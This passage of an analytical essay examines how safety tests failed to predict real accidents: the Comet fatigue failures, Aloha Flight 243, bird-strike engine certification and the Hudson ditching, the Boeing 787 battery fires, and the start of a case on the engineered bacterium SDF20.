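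The story is right that the corners concentrated the stress. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) describes a later tank test of another Comet, in which cracks appeared at the corners of nine windows and two escape hatches. But every crack started at a rivet hole near the opening, where the stress from the corner combined with the stress that any hole creates. The rivets attached the frame that reinforced the window.

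### Who was responsible, and what the rules required afterwards

The court found no negligence. It accepted that de Havilland had followed what was then good engineering practice and could not be blamed for trusting a strength test to rule out fatigue. The company's chief structural engineer, R. H. T. Harper, had known that the earlier overloads might lengthen the life of the nose section. But the section had survived more than twenty times as many loadings as any Comet had made flights, and Harper thought this margin was large enough to outweigh any such effect. The court considered his view reasonable given what was known at the time.

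During the inquiry, the Air Registration Board announced that it would require at least two airframes of certain new types, one to test for strength and one for fatigue. In 1956 the British rules began to require a fatigue test on a complete cabin "which has not been used previously for strength test work". This ruled out the earlier strength testing that had probably misled de Havilland, but fatigue tests still differed from service in other ways. Atkinson and colleagues applied only cabin pressure to their Comet, whereas the Farnborough engineers had also loaded the wings. The first failure took about twice as many cycles as at Farnborough, and cracks grew about a quarter as fast. The researchers concluded that the usual simplifications in fatigue tests probably make a structure seem to last longer than it would in service.

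They also found that by the time a crack was a quarter of an inch long, about 90 percent of the time from first loading to failure had passed, which made it hard to rely on inspection. De Havilland had used a safe-life approach, in which engineers set a period during which a part should not fail, and repair or replace it when that period ends. Boeing and other manufacturers preferred fail-safe designs, meant to survive a crack long enough for somebody to find it.

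### Aloha Flight 243

On 28 April 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands when about 18 feet of its upper cabin tore away at 24,000 feet. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1989) records 95 people aboard. The rush of air swept flight attendant Clarabelle Lansing out of the aircraft, but the pilots landed with everyone else alive. According to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 737-297 N73711, Thursday 28 April 1988*, the aircraft dated from 1969 and had made 89,680 flights, averaging only 24 minutes each.

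Boeing's engineers expected that the skin might crack. As Downer explains, they divided it into panels ten inches square, edged with strips called tear straps. When a crack reached a strap, it was supposed to turn, so that a single panel would flap open and let the air out without endangering the aircraft. For extra safety, the design allowed for a crack of up to 40 inches across two panels. Boeing tested this by driving two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, to imitate debris from a broken engine, and the skin flapped open as planned. The company also pressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights the aircraft was designed for, and found no major cracks.

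The weakness was in the joints where two sheets of skin overlapped. Boeing had riveted the sheets together and bonded them with a glue that came on refrigerated tape and was hard to apply. If workers applied the tape too cold, moisture condensed on it, and if they let it get too warm, it began to set early. Either mistake weakened the bond. Where the bond failed, which engineers call disbonding, salty air and water got in and corroded the metal, and the corrosion pushed the sheets further apart. This put more stress on the rivets, and cracks formed around their holes.

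Engineers already knew that small cracks could form at many rivet holes, but they thought inspectors would find any crack long before it reached 40 inches. That was reasonable for a crack growing from one place. But if rivet holes are an inch apart and cracks grow from both sides of every hole, neighboring cracks meet after each has grown less than half an inch. On the Aloha aircraft, a line of barely visible cracks quickly joined into an opening longer than 40 inches, which the tear straps could not contain.

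None of Boeing's tests had combined these conditions. The half fuselage went through 60,000 more pressurisations than the Aloha aircraft, but it was new, properly glued and in a dry laboratory. Boeing later tested an older airframe, but its joints were sound and it had not been operated in Hawaii throughout its service life. Pressurising a cabin rapidly can reproduce the number of flights in a long service life, but it can't reproduce the corrosion that develops over those years.

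After the accident, airlines and regulators put more emphasis on damage tolerance, in which engineers assume that a structure contains cracks, work out how fast they will grow, and schedule inspections to find them in time. But inspection alone is unreliable if many cracks can link up while each is still hard to see. In 1998 the FAA began requiring manufacturers of new types to show, with evidence from full-scale fatigue tests, that such widespread cracking would not occur within the aircraft's planned life. A 2010 rule also requires manufacturers to set a maximum number of flights or hours for which their evidence is valid, and airlines may not fly an aircraft beyond that limit unless new evidence supports an extension.

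### Epistemic accidents and normal accidents

Downer uses Aloha to develop the idea of the epistemic accident, which he contrasts with an older theory. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some disasters happen because several small, ordinary failures combine in a way nobody expected. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A blocked filter leaked moisture, which cut off cooling water. Backup valves happened to be closed, a tag hid the light that would have shown this, and a relief valve stuck while its indicator gave a false reading. Engineers had seen all these faults before, but a large plant has too many parts for them to anticipate every combination.

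Aloha does not fit this pattern, because a single structure failed from a familiar cause. In Perrow's scheme it would be a component failure, which careful people ought to be able to prevent. Downer disagrees, because the engineers based both the design and the tests on the same belief about how cracks grow, so the tests gave them no reason to doubt it. The accident is an example of the problem of relevance.

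| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Several ordinary failures combine | A well-founded belief proves false |
| Why nobody foresees it | There are too many possible combinations | The tests depend on the same belief |
| Where it is most likely | Complex systems in which one failure quickly affects other parts | New designs that go beyond past experience |
| Chance of a repeat | Very low for the same combination | High until engineers correct the belief |
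| What engineers can learn | Little, because the individual faults are familiar | How to correct the design and the tests |

The last two rows matter most for safety. If Three Mile Island had run unchanged for thousands of years, the same chain of faults might never have recurred. But the Comet that crashed near Naples very probably failed for the same reason as the one lost three months earlier, and other 737s of similar age and construction could have torn open as Aloha's did. Epistemic accidents are dangerous while the mistaken belief lasts, but investigators can learn from them. Downer adds that an accident doesn't count as epistemic if experts already knew about the mistake that caused it.

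### Was the Aloha accident unforeseeable?

The investigators' findings are hard to reconcile fully with Downer's claim that the Aloha accident was neither foreseeable nor preventable. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, the Safety Board concluded that the probable cause was the failure of Aloha's maintenance programme to detect the disbonding. A passenger had noticed a long crack in the skin while boarding but did not tell the crew. The aircraft's short flights were also a known feature of Aloha's business. Airways' *Aloha Airlines Flight 243* reports that the aircraft built up flights at twice the rate Boeing had assumed in its maintenance advice.

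According to the Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident*, Safety Board member Jim Burnett said that before the accident, Boeing had told airlines in a bulletin to replace rivets along the fuselage, but the FAA's own directive had been vague about what they had to do. Another member, Joseph Nall, dissented from the decision to blame Aloha and wanted to spread responsibility across the airline system, which had been slow to deal with ageing aircraft.

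Downer replies that American accident reports conventionally assign blame, and that maintenance looks messy wherever investigators examine it closely. Aloha insisted that it had complied with every FAA requirement, and it seems to have faced few sanctions, if any. These points weaken the case against Aloha, but they don't explain away Boeing's bulletin. The industry knew that the joints on early 737s could come apart and crack, and better maintenance might have prevented the accident. But engineers were surprised that the cracks could link up so fast and defeat the tear straps, and Downer's account fits that part of the accident well.

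The Comet is a better example of an epistemic accident. The manufacturer and the certifying body shared the mistaken belief, and a court that had heard both sides found it reasonable. However, Harper knew that the earlier overloads might have affected the test, and was wrong only about the size of the effect.

Downer uses Aloha to illustrate an argument that rests on logic. If even the best evidence leaves some doubt, and false beliefs cause some accidents, then a few of those beliefs will have been reasonable. That seems right, but it does not show how common such accidents are. Downer offers no simple way to tell a reasonable mistake from a careless one, and accepts that a company could use the idea to escape blame. Investigators cannot decide whether an accident was epistemic just from knowing that the design passed a test. They also have to find out what people knew at the time and what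 they did about it.

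## Bird-strike tests on jet engines: realistic or repeatable

Bird strikes vary far more than the loads that fatigue an airliner's cabin. Every flight stretches the cabin in much the same way, so engineers testing for fatigue know what to reproduce. A bird that hits an engine may be a sparrow of about an ounce or a swan of nearly 18 pounds, it may be alone or in a flock, and it may hit the edge of the engine or the middle. Manufacturers can test only a few of these combinations, and regulators have to choose which.

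The effect of a bird strike depends largely on which part of the engine the bird enters. The large fan at the front pushes most of the air around the core, and this air produces about 70 percent of the thrust. The rest enters the core, where the engine compresses it, burns fuel in it and uses the hot gas to turn the fan. An engine with bent fan blades can usually keep running at lower thrust, but serious damage to the core can stop it.

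### How the test works

*Epistemological Chicken* (Downer, 2009) describes how engineers test a jet engine against bird strikes. They bolt the engine to an outdoor stand and run it at high power. They can't easily move the engine towards the bird, so they fire dead birds into it from a compressed-air cannon. Under the rule Downer studied, an engine had to take one four-pound bird, then a quick volley of up to eight 1.5-pound birds, and another of up to sixteen three-ounce birds.

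The engine was allowed to stop after the four-pound bird hit it, as long as it did not catch fire, throw fragments through its casing, overload its mountings or become impossible to shut down. After the smaller birds hit it, it had to keep running for five minutes and lose no more than a quarter of its thrust. The standard was stricter for smaller birds because they often fly in flocks, and a flock can hit both engines, which is one reason engines do not fail independently.

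The FAA replaced this rule in 2000 and has extended it twice since. The current version, eCFR's *Bird ingestion*, sets the weights and numbers according to the size of the engine's inlet. An engine the size of those on many Airbus A320s would have to pass these tests:

| Test | Birds | Engine setting | Bird speed | What the engine must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single large bird | One of 6 lb, aimed at the fan | Full take-off power | 200 knots | Stay safe, though it may stop |
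| Medium flock | One of 2.5 lb aimed at the core, and four of 1.5 lb across the rest of the engine | Full take-off power | The most damaging speed in normal flight up to 1,500 feet | Lose no more than 25% of its thrust and run for 20 minutes |
| Core test, added in 2023 | One of 2.5 lb, aimed to get as much as possible into the core | Lowest power expected when climbing through 3,000 feet | 261 knots | Recover to at least half of take-off thrust and run for 20 minutes |

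Larger engines must also take a single "large flocking bird" of 4 to 5.5 pounds and keep producing at least half their thrust.

Engineers still have to judge whether a trial counts. Downer reports that if an engine fails because two birds hit the same blade, the FAA may consider the result unrepresentative and allow another attempt. A pass may also not count if the birds missed the required spots.

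### Which birds, how many and how fast

The rule fixes the weight of each bird but not its species. Testers often use chickens, which are cheap and easy to get but rarely fly into engines. The FAA prefers them freshly killed, because a frozen bird may still contain ice or may have dried out while thawing. Species matters partly because each fan blade cuts a slice from the bird, and a denser bird gives a heavier slice. *The Development of a Substitute Artificial Bird* (Budgey, 2000) gives the density of a chicken as 1.04 grams per cubic centimetre and that of a herring gull as 0.89. On density alone, a chicken is probably a harsher test than a gull of the same weight.

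Critics also say that the volleys are too small to represent flocks. Downer cites an airliner that left 430 dead starlings on a runway in Dallas, but that count does not show how many went into the engines. Eschenfelder (2000), in *Jet Engine Certification Standards*, cites a computer model of collisions between flocks and a large engine. In 95 percent of the multiple strikes it simulated, the engine took in no more than nine starlings, four gulls or three Canada geese. If the model is right, a volley of sixteen small birds is more than enough to represent a strike by a flock of them.

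Eschenfelder, who represented an American pilots' union, accepted the small-bird test and had a stronger complaint about weight. Birds of 1.5 pounds included solitary hawks and owls, but the gulls and ducks that aircraft hit most often weighed two to three pounds and flew in flocks. The rule also required no test with a bird as heavy as a goose, although the number of Canada geese living year-round in the United States had quadrupled since 1987.

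The argument about speed is harder to settle. Critics wanted testers to fire the large bird at 250 knots, the usual speed limit below 10,000 feet, instead of 200. The FAA replied in *Airworthiness Standards; Bird Ingestion* (2000) that a faster bird does more damage to stationary parts but not necessarily to a spinning blade. The bird's speed affects both the size of the slice the blade cuts from it and the angle of impact, so damage to most conventional fans peaks somewhere between 150 and 220 knots. The pilots' union called this an unproven assumption. Downer, who followed the dispute, found that both sides eventually relied on untested assumptions.

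Choosing where to aim is similarly difficult, because the conditions hardest on one part of an engine may be easy on another. Under the older rule, testers fired the four-pound bird at the fan and never at the core.

### The case for an artificial bird

If one engine survives being hit by a chicken and another fails after being hit by a duck, testers can't be sure whether the engines or the birds caused the different results. Manufacturers could make the results comparable by firing identical projectiles, but these would not resemble any particular bird.

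Budgey argues that real birds offer less realism than they seem to. A test with a real bird represents a collision with that one bird, whereas an aircraft may hit almost any species, of any age and condition. To learn what a typical strike does, testers would have to repeat the trial many times at great expense. Budgey worked with a group of manufacturers and regulators that measured 34 species, normally ten birds of each, and fitted a formula relating density to weight:

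density = 1.148 − 0.063 × log₁₀(mass in grams)

For a bird of 2.5 pounds (1,134 grams), the formula gives a density of 0.96 grams per cubic centimetre, and a second formula gives a diameter of 8.4 centimetres. A manufacturer could then mould a cylinder or ellipsoid of that density and diameter, usually from gelatine, and every competitor could fire an identical one.

The argument against relying on one chicken is persuasive, but an average bird does not represent the unusual ones that may do the most damage. Budgey suggests that testers could use the densest species instead if they want a stricter test. The early designs also ignored differences in density within the body and did not yet account for how well a bird resists splitting. Budgey accepted that the designs needed extensive side-by-side trials with real birds, but testers would still have to choose which real birds to use. The FAA's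 rule now permits substitutes that the agency has accepted.

### How regulators choose the conditions

Regulators settle most of these disputes by fixing the things they can measure, such as weight, number and engine power, and using service records to decide how severe to make them. The FAA's aim in 2000 was that birds should create a hazard no more than once in 100 million flights. From records covering about 90 million flights, it estimated how often birds of each weight entered more than one engine, m, and what share of the engines that took in such birds lost at least half their power, q. The chance that a twin-engined aircraft would lose that much power on both sides was then

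m × q²

Suppose birds of a certain weight enter both engines once in a million flights, and one engine in ten then loses half its power. The chance that both engines lose half their power on a given flight is 0.000001 × 0.1², or one in 100 million. The agency did not try to cover the worst possible strike, which it considered impossible to predict and too severe for current engines to survive.

A standard test is better for comparing designs than for predicting failures in use. If two engines are tested with the same birds under the same conditions, any difference in damage probably comes from the engines. To predict failures, evaluators also need to know how often each kind of strike happens and how the engine responds to strikes unlike the test. The FAA had to get that information from aircraft in service. Developers of AI models face a similar choice between standardised and realistic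 tests.

### US Airways Flight 1549

On 15 January 2009 an Airbus A320 with 155 people aboard flew into a flock of Canada geese at about 2,800 feet, less than two minutes after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all their thrust. The pilots landed on the Hudson River, and everyone survived.

The engines had passed every test required of them, and some that were stricter. According to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the manufacturer had fired these birds at engines of the type:

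- seven birds of 1.5 pounds, two of them into the core
- one bird of four pounds, at the fan
- single birds of 2.5 pounds, in five tests aimed at different parts of the engine, including the core
- two more birds of 1.5 pounds, into the core after a redesign.

On Flight 1549, each engine took in at least two geese of about eight pounds, and one of them went into the core. The fan blades bent but stayed in one piece. In each core, two of the fixed vanes that guide the air broke off and started a chain of damage through the compressor. The investigator Reichel notes in *US Airways Flight 1549 Ditching on the Hudson River* that both engines shut down safely. The large-bird test requires only a safe shutdown, but it assesses one engine at a time, and the flock disabled both.

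The danger was already familiar when Peggy Gilligan, the FAA's head of aviation safety, testified that the circumstances were "simply unprecedented". Nine years earlier, Eschenfelder had listed four encounters with flocks that damaged both engines of an airliner, and in two of them an engine failed. Downer recalls a worse case from 1960, when an airliner hit starlings after leaving Boston and crashed into the water, killing 62 people.

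When the FAA was preparing its large-flocking-bird test, the NTSB had also objected that some flocking birds weigh more than eight pounds, and asked for tests of the worst case, including engines with worn fan blades. The FAA refused in *Airworthiness Standards; Engine Bird Ingestion* (2007), fifteen months before the accident, saying that its data covered 325 million flights and that designing for a theoretical worst case would be impractical. A different answer would not have saved Flight 1549's engines, because the new rule applied only to later designs. But the decision makes it hard to argue that nobody had considered birds as heavy as those geese.

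After the accident, the NTSB largely agreed with the FAA about the limits of engineering. People in the industry told NTSB investigators that an engine able to survive an eight-pound goose in its core would be too heavy and perform too poorly to be practical. A protective screen would add at least 1,000 pounds per engine, could ice up, and might break and go into the engine.

### Why full power was an easy test of the core

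The investigators did find a weakness in the test. It required the fan to run at full speed, but on Flight 1549 the fans were turning at only about 80 percent. Full speed is probably hardest on the fan blades because they hit the bird with the most energy, but a slower fan is worse for the core.

As a bird passes through the fan, the spinning blades fling its remains outwards, away from the core. If the fan rotates at speed ω and the bird arrives at speed v, the time it spends among the blades is proportional to 1/v, and the distance it moves outwards is roughly proportional to

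(ω/v)²

A bird arriving at 261 knots with the fan at 80 percent of full speed moves outwards only (0.8 × 200/261)², or about 0.38, times as far as one arriving at 200 knots with the fan at full speed, so more of it enters the core. This calculation leaves out blade shape and how the bird breaks up, but manufacturers' simulations also show more material entering the core at lower fan speeds.

Changes in engine design had made the problem worse. An advisory group reported in 2015 that modern fan blades were wider than those in use when the FAA wrote its medium-bird test. A wider blade stays in contact with the bird longer and throws more of it clear of the core. Two engines could therefore pass the same test at full power even if one had a much weaker core, so the test was not always a fair way to compare designs either.

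### The test at climb speed

The FAA adopted a new test in *Medium Flocking Bird Test at Climb Condition* (2023), fourteen years after the accident. EASA's *Appendix to Decision 2018/014/R* (2018) records that European regulators had already consulted on their own core test.

In the American test, engineers set the fan to the lowest speed expected when the aircraft climbs through 3,000 feet. They fire one bird at 261 knots, as heavy as the heaviest bird in the medium-flock test for that size of engine. They leave the throttle alone for the first minute, and thrust may fall below half of the take-off level if moving the throttle can restore it. The engine must then run for another 19 minutes at various settings. If the manufacturer shows that no part of the bird would reach the core in a climb, it must instead run a test with the engine at the low power used for landing and the bird at 209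 knots.

The engine maker GE wanted an exemption for the largest engines, which had no reported power losses from birds in the core between 1999 and 2009. The FAA replied that aircraft with such engines made fewer than two million flights a year, too few to justify an exemption. By the 3/T rule, even 20 million flights without a loss would support only an upper limit of about one loss per seven million flights. GE also argued that the existing test already seemed to cover the core, because engineers regularly found bird remains in or near it afterward. But remains can get there after a bird hits another part of the engine, so finding them does not show that the core took a serious blow.

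The new test corrects the fan speed, but it would not have shown whether an engine could survive the bird strike on Flight 1549. For an engine of that size, the test bird weighs 2.5 pounds. An eight-pound goose, at the speed the aircraft was flying, carried more than two and a half times as much energy as that bird does at the test speed of 261 knots. The rule also applies only to engines whose makers seek certification after it took effect in June 2023, so it does not cover the LEAP, a recent engine whose manufacturer builds nearly 3,000 a year.

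## The Boeing 787 battery: two failures where almost none were predicted

In 2004, Boeing told the FAA that its new 787 would carry large lithium-ion batteries. The agency could base its bird-strike tests on what birds had done to engines over tens of millions of flights, but it had no comparable record for these batteries. Each aircraft has two of the same model. The main battery powers selected equipment and provides backup if other sources of power fail. The other starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that generates electricity.

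Two batteries, one of each kind, failed nine days apart in January 2013. According to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the whole fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours, and Boeing had predicted about one such failure in ten million flight hours. Nobody died, but the world's 787s were grounded for about three months.

### Special conditions for a new kind of battery

Lithium-ion batteries are lighter than older types that store the same energy, and they recharge quickly. They are also more prone to thermal runaway, in which a cell gets so hot that it keeps heating itself, and the liquid inside the 787's cells can burn. Makers of phones and electric vehicles had already run into safety problems with lithium-ion batteries, and no large airliner before the 787 had used one as its main battery.

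The FAA decided that its existing rules did not adequately cover these hazards. In such cases it can write special conditions, which are meant to provide the same level of safety as the ordinary rules. In 2007 it issued nine for the 787's batteries. Among other things, Boeing had to keep the cells at safe temperatures, prevent dangerous build-ups of gas and control charging automatically. The second condition required the design to rule out self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure.

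That wording seems to cover what later happened, but Boeing and the FAA read it narrowly. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014), their representatives testified that they had thought it was relevant only to failures with both smoke and fire. They had also believed that only overcharging could cause an uncontrolled increase.

### How Boeing arrived at one in ten million

Boeing hired the French company Thales to design the part of the electrical system that included the batteries, and Thales hired the Japanese manufacturer GS Yuasa to make them. Each battery has eight cells. If the pressure in a cell gets too high, a disc bursts and releases hot gas and liquid. Engineers call this venting.

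Boeing's 2009 safety assessment treated venting with fire separately from venting without fire. It classed a battery fire as catastrophic, so the limit was one fire in a billion hours. The analysts knew of only one cause of fire, overcharging, and Boeing required enough protective electronics to make overcharging extremely improbable. The estimated probability of fire therefore depended on those electronics and not on how often cells failed by themselves.

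Boeing classed venting with smoke but no fire as hazardous, which meant it could happen no more than once in ten million hours. One possible cause was an internal short circuit, in which the positive and negative layers inside a cell touch. Boeing needed to know how much damage a short circuit would do and how often one would happen.

In November 2006, GS Yuasa drove a steel nail into one cell of a fully charged battery to assess the damage an internal short circuit would cause. The cell heated up and vented smoke. The neighbouring cells got warmer but did not vent, and nothing caught fire. Boeing concluded that an internal short circuit would disable one cell and produce smoke that the ventilation system could remove. The FAA accepted this, and the certification programme did not include a test of an internal short circuit.

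To estimate the frequency, GS Yuasa turned to about 14,000 large industrial cells that it had already sold, because the 787's cells had no service record. It knew of no failures among them. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Emergency Evacuation Using Slides* (2014) explains that GS Yuasa assumed a constant failure rate, used a confidence level of 60 percent and adjusted the result for cell size. After T hours without a failure, the upper limit at that confidence level is

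λ = −ln(0.4)/T ≈ 0.92/T

The more usual 95 percent level gives 3/T. As an illustration, if each of the 14,000 cells had run for a year, the total would be about 123 million hours, and the 60 percent limit would be one failure in 134 million hours per cell. For the sixteen cells on a 787, the limit would be one failure in about eight million hours, close to Boeing's estimate.

### Two failures in nine days

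On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 that had just arrived in Boston, after the passengers and crew had left. A mechanic found two flames, each about three inches long, at the front of the battery for the auxiliary power unit. The aircraft had flown only 169 hours since delivery. On 16 January, the main battery failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 as it climbed over Japan. The pilots landed at Takamatsu, and four people suffered minor injuries on the evacuation slides. In each case, one cell probably short-circuited internally, and the failure spread to most of the others.

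The fleet had flown 51,662 hours by then. At Boeing's predicted rate, the expected number of ventings was 0.005, and the chance of two or more was about one in 75,000. The observed rate was about one venting per 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the prediction.

Two events are too few to determine the true rate. If such failures happen independently and at a constant rate, the 95 percent range runs from about one failure per 210,000 hours to one per 7,000. The observed rate is also somewhat inflated because the count of hours stops at the second failure. But even the lowest rate in that range is nearly fifty times the predicted rate, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation.

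The failure rate may not have been constant either. A third battery failed in January 2014, and all three aircraft were based in Tokyo, where they stood in freezing weather. If cold contributes to the failures, they would cluster in winter, and the rate over a whole year would be lower. The Japan Transport Safety Board thought three cases were too few to establish that cold contributes, but suggestive enough that the possibility shouldn't be ignored. By its count, the three failures occurred in less than 250,000 flight hours, a rate still about 120 times the one predicted.

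The Boston failure is also evidence against the separate figure for fire. The Japanese investigators found no sign of fire at Takamatsu, but the NTSB concluded that the Boston battery had released smoke and fire, and it ruled out overcharging. One fire in 52,000 hours is weak evidence of the long-run rate of fires, but it shows that the analysts had missed a cause that protection against overcharging could not address.

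### What the nail test left out

GS Yuasa tested a development version of the battery, with venting discs arranged differently from those in the final design. The battery wasn't connected to a charger, and its metal case wasn't grounded, whereas on the aircraft a wire connects the case to the electrical grounding system. The test also took place well below the battery's maximum operating temperature of 70 °C. GS Yuasa and Boeing said there had been other nail tests, but the NTSB could find no documentation of them.

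After the failures, investigators in both countries drove nails into complete batteries of the type in service.

| Test | Case grounded | Starting temperature | Cells that vented |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | No | Not controlled | 1 |
| Japanese investigators, 2013 | Yes | 70 °C | 4 before the test ended |
| Japanese investigators, 2013 | Yes | 30 °C | All 8 |
| Japanese investigators, 2013 | No | 30 °C | 1 |
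| NTSB, 2014 | Yes | 11–14 °C | 1 |
| NTSB, 2014 | No | 70 °C | All 8 |

The Japanese investigators concluded that the missing ground wire very likely explained the result in 2006. In their tests, the damaged cell swelled until it touched a steel bar that braces the case. When the case was grounded, currents of up to 1,630 amps flowed through the wire, and electric arcs between the cell and the bar added heat that helped the failure spread. The investigators found no trace of arcing in tests without the wire.

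The American results complicate this explanation. In the NTSB's cooler test, the case was grounded and arcs welded the damaged cell to it, but no other cell vented. In the hot test, all eight cells vented with no sign of such arcs. Grounding and heat both seem to make the failure more likely to spread, but with only one test of each combination, nobody can tell how much of the difference was chance. GS Yuasa might have grounded its battery in 2006 and still seen only one cell vent, so it needed to run a more realistic test more than once.

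How hot a cell gets also depends on how testers cause the short circuit. When the NTSB compared three methods on single cells, the highest temperature at the same point on the cell case ranged from about 240 °C to 375 °C. A test with a nail may therefore be milder than a defect that develops inside a cell over months of use.

### Borrowing another battery's record

The industrial cells resembled the 787's cells in structure but had different chemical ingredients. GS Yuasa argued that a cell's failure rate depends mainly on its mechanical design and how it is made, and that different ingredients might change the effects of a failure but not its probability.

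The NTSB accepted that manufacturers commonly borrow data in this way when two products face similar stresses. But it found no documented comparison of how the two kinds of cell would be used. Only the aircraft cells, for example, would go through repeated altitude changes. Ladkin and Littlewood ask for the same kind of comparison before software counts as "proven in use".

The Japanese investigators also criticised the 60 percent confidence level and thought GS Yuasa should have used 90 or 95 percent. The criticism is fair, but even 95 percent would have raised the estimated failure rate only about 3.3 times, and the observed rate was nearly 400 times the estimate. A confidence level accounts for chance variation in the sample but not for the possibility that the sample came from the wrong kind of battery.

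Boeing also had less reassuring evidence from the 787 battery itself. In November 2006, a development battery caught fire while charging at Securaplane, the charger's manufacturer. In July 2009, a cell vented during tests of the complete electrical system. Investigators at the time suspected an internal short circuit in both cases, along with improper charging. Engineers changed the design to prevent such charging, and the FAA knew about both events. Neither battery had been in normal use, so the two failures could not simply be added to a service record. They were still a reason to doubt an estimate that relied on a different product having had no failures.

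### What investigators wanted from certification

The NTSB asked the FAA to develop a test that forces one cell into thermal runaway under worst-case conditions, with the battery installed as it would be on the aircraft. It also wanted independent experts to advise on new technology early in certification, because manufacturers settle their designs years before an aircraft enters service.

Outside experts might well have helped. By 2000, researchers supporting American government programmes on car batteries had found that an internal short circuit could cause thermal runaway that might spread to other cells, sometimes with fire. It is hard to call the 787 failures epistemic accidents in Downer's sense when specialists in another industry already knew of the danger.

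The NTSB also found that Boeing's assessment never stated the assumption that a failure would stay in one cell, which made it harder for reviewers to challenge. It recommended that manufacturers identify and justify such assumptions, and show which tests or analyses address each special condition. Draft FAA guidance Boeing was using already advised extra caution in the analysis or design wherever a critical assumption could not be fully justified. The Japanese investigators asked the FAA to have manufacturers test equipment under simulated flight conditions and to review the estimated failure rate.

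A Boeing representative defended the original work as "state of the art in testing" and pointed out that the failure had not spread in the qualification tests, the nail test or the 2009 venting. The NTSB replied that none of the qualification tests had driven a cell into thermal runaway, and that the 2009 test was not designed to study whether a failure would spread. In August 2014 the FAA said it was working with an industry committee to add an internal short-circuit test to the battery standard. It was still deciding how to bring in outside experts.

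### A steel box for an unexplained failure

Investigators never established why the first cells short-circuited, partly because the heat had destroyed much of the evidence. Possible causes included stray metal particles, wrinkles in the electrodes and lithium deposits that form when a battery is charged in the cold. The French investigation bureau, which took part in the American inquiry, called the short circuit only a "way point" in the chain of events and wanted the findings to state that the root cause was unknown.

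Nobody had identified the cause of the failures, so Boeing could not be sure of preventing another. It reduced the charging voltage, tightened checks on manufacturing and put more insulation between the cells. In case another battery failed, it also enclosed each one in a sealed stainless steel box, with a duct to carry gas out of the aircraft. The special conditions had not required a box. The FAA approved the changes in April 2013, and the 787 returned to service.

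The new enclosure made the safety case easier to test, because engineers could destroy a battery on purpose and see whether anything escaped, without waiting for a rare defect to appear. Boeing did this by heating a cell inside the enclosure until it vented.

A few such tests still can't establish ultra-high reliability. If batteries vent once in 26,000 hours and every escape from the box is catastrophic, the box must fail no more than once in about 39,000 ventings to meet the limit of one catastrophe in a billion hours. By the 3/T rule, testers would have to destroy more than 100,000 batteries to show that. The better argument for the box is that eight cells hold a limited amount of energy, so engineers can calculate the worst load and build in a margin.

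Containment also does not keep the battery working. In several tests, a venting cell caused a switch inside the battery to open and cut off its power. The Japan Transport Safety Board asked the FAA to assess how this would affect an aircraft in flight, where the main battery may be needed after other power sources fail.

The redesigned battery had its first known failure in service on 14 January 2014, on a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Narita airport near Tokyo. One cell vented, and the other seven kept their normal voltage. The box held the liquid and the duct carried the gas outside, as intended, but this failure was milder than those of 2013.

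Failures may also have become rarer, since there were two in the first 52,000 hours and one in roughly the next 200,000. But if the redesign had not changed the failure rate, there would still have been about a one in nine chance of at least two of the three failures falling in the earlier period. Both investigations reported in 2014, too early to settle whether the new battery fails less often.

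## An engineered soil bacterium and the antibody TGN1412: safety tests on living systems

Boeing could enclose a battery in a steel box without knowing why it had failed, but farmers could not enclose a bacterium spread on their fields, where it might multiply and travel. A drug's effects depend on the body of the person who takes it. Before anyone takes such risks, testers use substitutes, such as a pot of soil for a field or a monkey for a human. Scientists still disagree about what tests in pots of soil showed about an engineered bacterium called SDF20. Monkeys stayed well on doses of the drug TGN1412 hundreds of times higher than the dose that put six men in intensive care.

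### A bacterium that turns straw into alcohol

American farmers often burned the straw left after harvest to prevent crop disease, and in Oregon the smoke had caused fatal pile-ups on highways. *Good Intentions and Engineering Organisms that Kill Wheat* (Ingham, 1999) describes a proposed alternative. Farmers would rake the straw into containers, let bacteria ferment it into alcohol, and spread the leftover sludge, which would still contain live bacteria, on their fields as fertiliser.

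The bacterium was a strain of *Klebsiella planticola*, a common species that lives around plant roots. Its parent strain, SDF15, apparently had a mutation that blocked its normal way of making alcohol. Researchers gave SDF15 a gene from another bacterium that let it make alcohol in a different way, and called the result SDF20. They had published this work by 1989, although Downer places it in the late 1990s.

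*Effects of Klebsiella planticola SDF20 on soil biota and wheat growth* (Holmes, Ingham and colleagues, 1999) reports tests of the strain in microcosms, small containers that stand in for an ecosystem. The researchers used sandy soil, planted wheat in half of the microcosms, and compared SDF20 with its parent strain. They also counted nematodes, tiny worms that feed on bacteria and fungi.

| Treatment | Wheat | Nematodes |
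|---|---|---|
| SDF20, with wheat | Died | Bacteria-eaters and fungus-eaters increased |
| SDF15, with wheat | Survived | Only bacteria-eaters increased |
| Either strain, no wheat | None planted | No change |

Neither strain affected the activity of the soil's own bacteria and fungi. The researchers concluded that SDF20 could persist in some soils long enough to change soil life, and that further work should establish to what extent this would happen outdoors.

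Accounts of how the wheat died vary. Ingham describes jars of ordinary farm soil in which every plant with SDF20 was dead after about a week. But in a letter printed by Krebs (2001) in *Searching for a Fair Resolution Concerning Controversial Story*, Ingham quotes the published paper as describing plants with SDF20 as "chlorotic and wilting" (yellowed and drooping) at the end of the eight-week experiment. The jars may have been a separate part of Michael Holmes's doctoral research. If so, critics who searched for a published report of that part found none.

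### From pots of wheat to all the plants on land

In February 2001, Ingham testified for the Green Party before a New Zealand royal commission on genetic modification that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved SDF20 for field testing (Ingham 2001, *Dr. Elaine Ingham's Testimony (Executive Summary) before the (New Zealand) Royal Commission*). She argued that a single release would probably have spread it around the world. Because its relatives live on the roots of every plant that anyone has checked, she said, the alcohol could have killed "conceivably all terrestrial plants".

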